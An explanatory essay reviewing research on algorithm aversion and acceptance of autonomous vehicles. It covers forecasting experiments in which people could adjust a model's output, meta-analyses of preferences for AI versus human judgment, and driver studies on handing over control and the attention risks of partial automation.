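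Surveys that try to predict who intends to use driverless cars often include a measure called control, but it tends to mean something other than influence over how the car drives. In *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people about "perceived behavioral control", which is mainly the feeling that one is capable of using the car. A person can feel capable of using a driverless taxi while having no influence over how it drives. The study linked this feeling to trust and to the intention to use the cars, but could not establish whether the feeling came before or after the trust. Other surveys measure locus of control, a personality trait that describes how far people think events depend on their own actions. Bhide and colleagues cite a study in which this trait strongly affected attitudes to automated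 cars.

Larger surveys don't always measure control. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, analysed 2019 survey answers from 2,000 South Koreans. They tested whether perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust, knowledge and the technology's image predicted acceptance, and found that knowledge, image and perceived risk were among the factors that did. Because the survey didn't measure control, it can't show whether control would have improved the prediction.

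Comparisons between two kinds of taxi are more informative, because the passenger doesn't drive in either. Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students about a taxi, driven either by a human or by itself, that was as safe as the average driver. On a ten-point scale, the students rated the risk as less acceptable in the self-driving taxi (4.7 against 5.4). In a statistical model, lower trust accounted for about two thirds of this difference. When the researchers asked 273 South Korean students how willing they would be to ride, the self-driving taxi scored about 1.5 points lower. In the model, fear and dread (1.2 points) and trust (0.4 points) together accounted for the whole difference.

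These results suggest that control has little separate effect on the choice between two taxis, though they don't rule one out. Passengers can ask a human driver to slow down or pull over, and being unable to do so in a driverless taxi may be one reason people trust it less. Control would then matter even though it added nothing to a model that already included trust and fear. The researchers also measured trust and fear at the same time as willingness to ride. Saying that a ride would be frightening is very close to saying that one would rather not take it, so fear may describe the reluctance more than explain it.

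Lower trust may also mean that the students did not believe what the researchers told them about the car's safety. Someone who suspects that companies exaggerate may ask for a car five times as safe, hoping to get one twice as safe. That would be a reasonable response to doubtful claims, but in a survey it would look the same as a stricter standard for machines.

Control probably matters more to people who would be giving up driving their own car, because they would lose the sense of protection that McKenna found in drivers. None of these surveys measured that loss together with trust and perceived safety, so its size is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to vary how much control people have while keeping the car equally safe.

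## Experiments that let people keep some control over the machine

Researchers have varied control in this way with forecasts rather than cars. The work grew out of the narrower question of why people turn down an algorithm that forecasts better than they do. An algorithm here means any fixed procedure for turning data into a forecast, usually a statistical formula far simpler than today's AI.

### Losing confidence after seeing errors

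Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people in a university laboratory play business school admissions officers. Participants used details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience to forecast the percentile at which real former students had ranked in their class. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same details in the records of hundreds of past students.

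The experiment randomly split participants into four groups for a practice stage. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third made its own forecasts and saw the model's as well as the true results, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten students in the next stage, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

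In every group, the model's forecasts would have earned participants more than their own forecasts, with overall averages of $1.78 and $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

The pattern held when 354 other people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole cause. It also held, though more weakly, when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In a study of 410 people using that task, the effect among those who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036 people.

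Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model's results. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 in the control group and 2.5 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

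Inflated expectations may explain part of the loss. In the study of 1,036 people, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17 right. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2. People who had seen the results estimated about 15 for the model and 8 for themselves. Both estimates were about half the control group's, so on this measure people did not lower their expectations of the model proportionally more than their expectations of themselves. But the model's expected lead shrank from 14 states to 7, and a majority chose the model only among people who were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Those who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human.

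### A limited right to adjust the forecast

People who reject a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong might accept it if they could correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast the percentiles of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could rely on a model instead, and all of them learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

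Dietvorst and colleagues randomly varied what people could do with the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. In the laboratory version, 288 participants could earn a $5 bonus for an average error of up to 5 percentiles, and the bonus fell by $1 for every further 5 percentiles. A later online version had 816 participants, smaller bonuses and tighter limits.

| Version | What people could do if they chose the model | Chose the model (%) |
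|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Accept every forecast unchanged | 32 |
| Laboratory | Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76 |
| Laboratory | Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73 |
| Online | Accept every forecast unchanged | 47 |
| Online | Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71 |
| Online | Adjust every forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71 |
| Online | Adjust every forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68 |

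A fourth laboratory group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked, so it had no such choice to make.

Letting people adjust the forecasts at all had a large effect, and raising the limit on adjustments added little. With roughly 208 people in each online group, the margin of error for the difference between the 2-percentile and 10-percentile limits is about 9 points. The true difference could therefore be as large as 12 points, still well below the 21-point rise from allowing no adjustment to allowing 2 percentiles. People also used only part of their allowance, moving forecasts by 5 percentiles on average when allowed 10 and by 1.3 when allowed 2.

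An adjustment of 2 percentiles was worth almost no money. If someone had moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction, the model's typical error would have fallen from 17.5 to 15.5, and both errors earned the same online bonus of 20 cents. People therefore seem to have wanted only a small say in the result.

An earlier manuscript by Dietvorst and colleagues reports a successful replication using the airline task with 1,040 online participants. Forty-seven percent of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 75% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 5 ranks and 77% when they could replace 10 of the 20. The study shows that the result extends to another task, but it is not an independent check because the same team ran it.

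### Control or a wish to use one's own knowledge

These results are consistent with a desire for control, but the researchers measured satisfaction and confidence, not whether people felt in control. Another possible explanation is that people want to use what they think they know. Someone who believes that the model underrates children from poor families can act on that belief by adjusting the forecast, and may care more about doing so than about being in control. People were satisfied with tiny adjustments, which suggests that they were not calculating how much their knowledge would improve the forecasts. But few people would do that calculation, so this explanation remains possible.

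The procedure gave participants another reason to prefer an adjustable model. Even people who accepted the model unchanged had to enter 20 forecasts of their own, which were then ignored. Being allowed to adjust the model meant that their own forecasts could affect the result.

Another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that the effect of control has little to do with machines. They offered about 2,000 people forecasts from either an algorithm or another person, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other person's from 21% to 41%. People apparently dislike being bound by a judgment other than their own, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. They were also much more willing to use the algorithm's forecasts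 than the person's at the same stated accuracy, which is hard to explain if people generally dislike algorithms.

An experiment could test whether people accept forecasts they can adjust because they have control or because they can add what they know. Some people could reject a model's forecast and use a second model's instead, which would give them control but no way to add their knowledge. Others could give the model information but have no power over the result. If rejecting forecasts raised acceptance as much as adjusting them did, control would be the better explanation.

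More than half of Americans told Pew they wanted more control over AI in their lives, and the same distinction matters here. Some may want real power over decisions that affect them, while others might be content with a setting they can change. A company could cheaply satisfy those who want a setting without giving the others any of the power they want.

### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

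Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often follow an algorithm more readily than they follow other people. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured the influence of the advice with the formula

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The "weight on advice" is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. It averaged 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the earlier participants. At those averages, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice but only to 149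 on the other participants'.

The gap was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, most of them specialists in judgment and decision-making, the researchers on average predicted the opposite result.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg's participants never saw how the algorithm performed. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's results also either tended to prefer it or split about evenly. When Logg and colleagues repeated that condition with the airline task and 403 people, 66% chose the model's estimate over their own. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model. Much apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore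 be overconfidence, which also appears in people's ratings of their own driving.

Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 people recruited online and 70 professionals in American national security. The professionals gave advice less weight than the laypeople did, largely ignoring it whether it came from people or algorithms. Ignoring the algorithm's advice made their forecasts less accurate than the laypeople's. These professionals were experts in the subject of the forecasts, not in AI, so their behaviour does not contradict surveys in which AI experts view AI favourably. It does suggest that doctors or lawyers may resist AI advice in their own fields more than their clients do.

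People can also prefer an algorithm and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates, and told others that it came from one of those people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the individual's 0.24, but the most accurate answers required weights of about 1 and 0.5. Giving the algorithm more weight than the individual is algorithm appreciation, but giving it so much less than the best weight is closer to algorithm aversion.

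### Meta-analyses and current AI assistants

Three meta-analyses from 2025, which combine the results of many earlier experiments, also find that whether people prefer AI or a human depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't need to take account of an individual's circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer a human. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

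These two conditions help explain why someone might trust software with a sales forecast but not with their medical treatment. The evidence for them is indirect, though, because coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each study and how personal the task was. Logg's experiment on attraction also looks like an exception, since few tasks are more personal than predicting whether two people will like each other.

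Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI, of −0.21 standard deviations, across 440 results from 76,142 people. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to a human would be more favourable than a random person responding to AI about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance varies with context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

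In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) analysed 287 results from over 119,000 people. They distinguish AI used as a tool from AI that acts partly on its own, and report that acceptance depends on the AI's capability, role and breadth of expertise, and on how human it seems.

The experiments that Zehnle and colleagues combined span two decades, and many predate ChatGPT, so the average may not describe how people treat current assistants. Unlike the model in the 2015 experiments, a chatbot nearly always lets users adjust the result, because they can rephrase a request, reject an answer or edit it. This may be one reason why Americans' use of chatbots has kept growing although users often see them make mistakes. But many people also have no better source of help, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments could always use a human forecast instead. An AI agent that carries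 out a long task on its own gives its user fewer chances to make corrections, so the forecasting results suggest that people would accept it less readily.

### Handing over the wheel

Driving is a harder test because control is part of the activity and mistakes can kill. Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq (2023), in *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation*, put 68 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, meaning it could drive itself but might ask the human to take over. In each run of about five minutes, participants could hand over the driving or keep it.

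They handed it over in 129 of 172 runs, or 75%. The figure counts runs in which the driver gave up control at some point, not how often drivers took it back. The researchers varied the weather, the light, the traffic and whether the driver had a side task, such as reading a virtual newspaper or playing a game on a virtual phone. Adding up their counts for each scenario gives these results:

| Light | Handed over, with a side task | Handed over, without a side task |
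|---|---|---|
| Day | 33 of 45 runs (73%) | 28 of 41 runs (68%) |
| Night | 40 of 43 runs (93%) | 28 of 43 runs (65%) |

Darkness seems to have made drivers more willing to hand over control, but only when they had something else to do. Each person drove several runs, so the counts are less reliable than they would be with 172 different people. Still, they suggest that drivers weigh control against other uses of their attention, and will often give up control for something as minor as a phone game.

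Ansar and colleagues also divided drivers by locus of control, or how far they feel in charge of events. In the simulator, drivers who felt in charge varied more among themselves than the others did, so the trait alone probably doesn't predict well who will hand over control. Earlier researchers had expected these drivers to resist giving it up.

Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and students did more than two thirds of the runs. Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, took 30 people onto a German motorway in a Mercedes with a Level 3 system. The system worked at up to 60 kilometres an hour behind another vehicle and stayed on for about three minutes at a time. Before and after the drive, participants filled in questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 7.

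| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Intention to use such a car | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Importance of hands for controlling it | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Importance of feet for controlling it | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Importance of eyes for controlling it | 6.2 | 5.2 |

After a short ride, people thought physical control mattered less than they had before. The wish for control may come partly from inexperience and fade once people have seen a system work. But the participants already liked technology, every ride took place in easy conditions, and there was no comparison group. Trust was also not enough for everyone to stop monitoring the system. Nine of the 30 participants felt they had to keep doing so, although Level 3 automation lets drivers turn to other tasks until the car signals them to take over.

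Users of partial automation (Level 2), who have to supervise the car, describe more directly how being able to intervene affects how safe they feel. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched interviews with 99 users of a trial version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, a Level 2 system despite its name. They picked out passages about steering, braking or accelerating and recorded whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

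All 37 mentions of feeling unsafe, and 13 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe, concerned cases where the car had not done so. In some of the 13, the driver thought the car knew better. In two cases of bad braking, drivers felt safe because they could take over. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and the other pressed the brake whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast. The drivers had volunteered to test the software and answered a call on social media, so they were probably more forgiving than ordinary drivers.

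### The price of feeling in control

People who feel in control do not necessarily get better results. The third experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* examined both. In the first of two rounds, 818 people each made ten forecasts by an assigned method: using the model's forecasts unchanged, adjusting them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjusting them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not, and those limited to 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those with no limit.

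People then chose a method for the second round. Average errors were 17.9 percentiles for limited adjustment, 18.2 for the model alone, 20.3 for free adjustment and 24.5 for people's own forecasts. More careful people may have chosen better methods, but Dietvorst and colleagues had randomly assigned who was offered limited adjustment and who was offered free adjustment. Those offered free adjustment made larger errors overall and were no more satisfied.

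In a car, the main danger is that drivers can still intervene but stop paying enough attention to do so. When a system drives well for hours, the driver has nothing to do and their mind wanders. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite research showing that people who never experience a system's limits soon overestimate it and become careless. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a safety driver to take over in an emergency, but the driver was looking away from the road.

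An invented example shows how much attention matters. Suppose that a Level 2 car would cause 10 injury crashes per million miles if nobody intervened. With a driver who prevents a share *c* of them, the rate is

10 × (1 − *c*)

An alert driver who prevents 95% of crashes lowers the crash rate from 10 to 0.5. A distracted driver who prevents 60% lowers it only to 4, slightly worse than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for ordinary human driving. Both drivers have the same car and the same power to take over, and they may feel equally in control.

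Better software can even make such a car more dangerous. If engineers halve the number of errors to 5 per million miles, the car becomes safer only if the driver still prevents more than 90% of the crashes. The driver may not manage this, because fewer errors give them less reason to stay alert. This problem disappears only when the software is good enough to need no supervisor.

Interventions can also be wrong. A foot on the accelerator can cancel a necessary stop as well as a mistaken one. Another Tesla user in the study by Suryana and colleagues felt safe because the car had braked for the vehicle ahead faster than a human could.

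Partial automation also has benefits that could offset these risks. One user said that not having to watch the lane markings left more attention for threats further down the road. Whether the system makes drivers safer probably depends on whether they give that spare attention to the road or to their phones. Drivers in the Toronto simulator were most willing to hand over control when they had a distraction, which is some reason for pessimism.

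American drivers' growing preference for partial automation over cars that need no supervision may therefore reflect how safe they feel rather than how safe the cars are. Partial automation keeps them in the driver's role, where people tend to overrate their own influence.

Supervision also affects who takes the blame. Suryana and colleagues use a philosophical standard called meaningful human control. It requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people around it, such as a driver's wish to change lanes smoothly, and its actions must be traceable to at least one responsible human. A manufacturer can name the supervising driver as that human. But if the car gives a distracted driver two seconds to prevent a crash, the driver bears the responsibility without having had a realistic chance to act.

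The forecasting experiments suggest that one possible compromise is to give people limited control where their mistakes do little harm. A car could let passengers choose a gentler driving style, a longer following distance or a stop at the next safe place, while leaving emergency braking to the software. However, the people who settled for moving a forecast by 2 percentiles were risking only a few cents, and someone who can no longer steer their car might find such choices a poor substitute.
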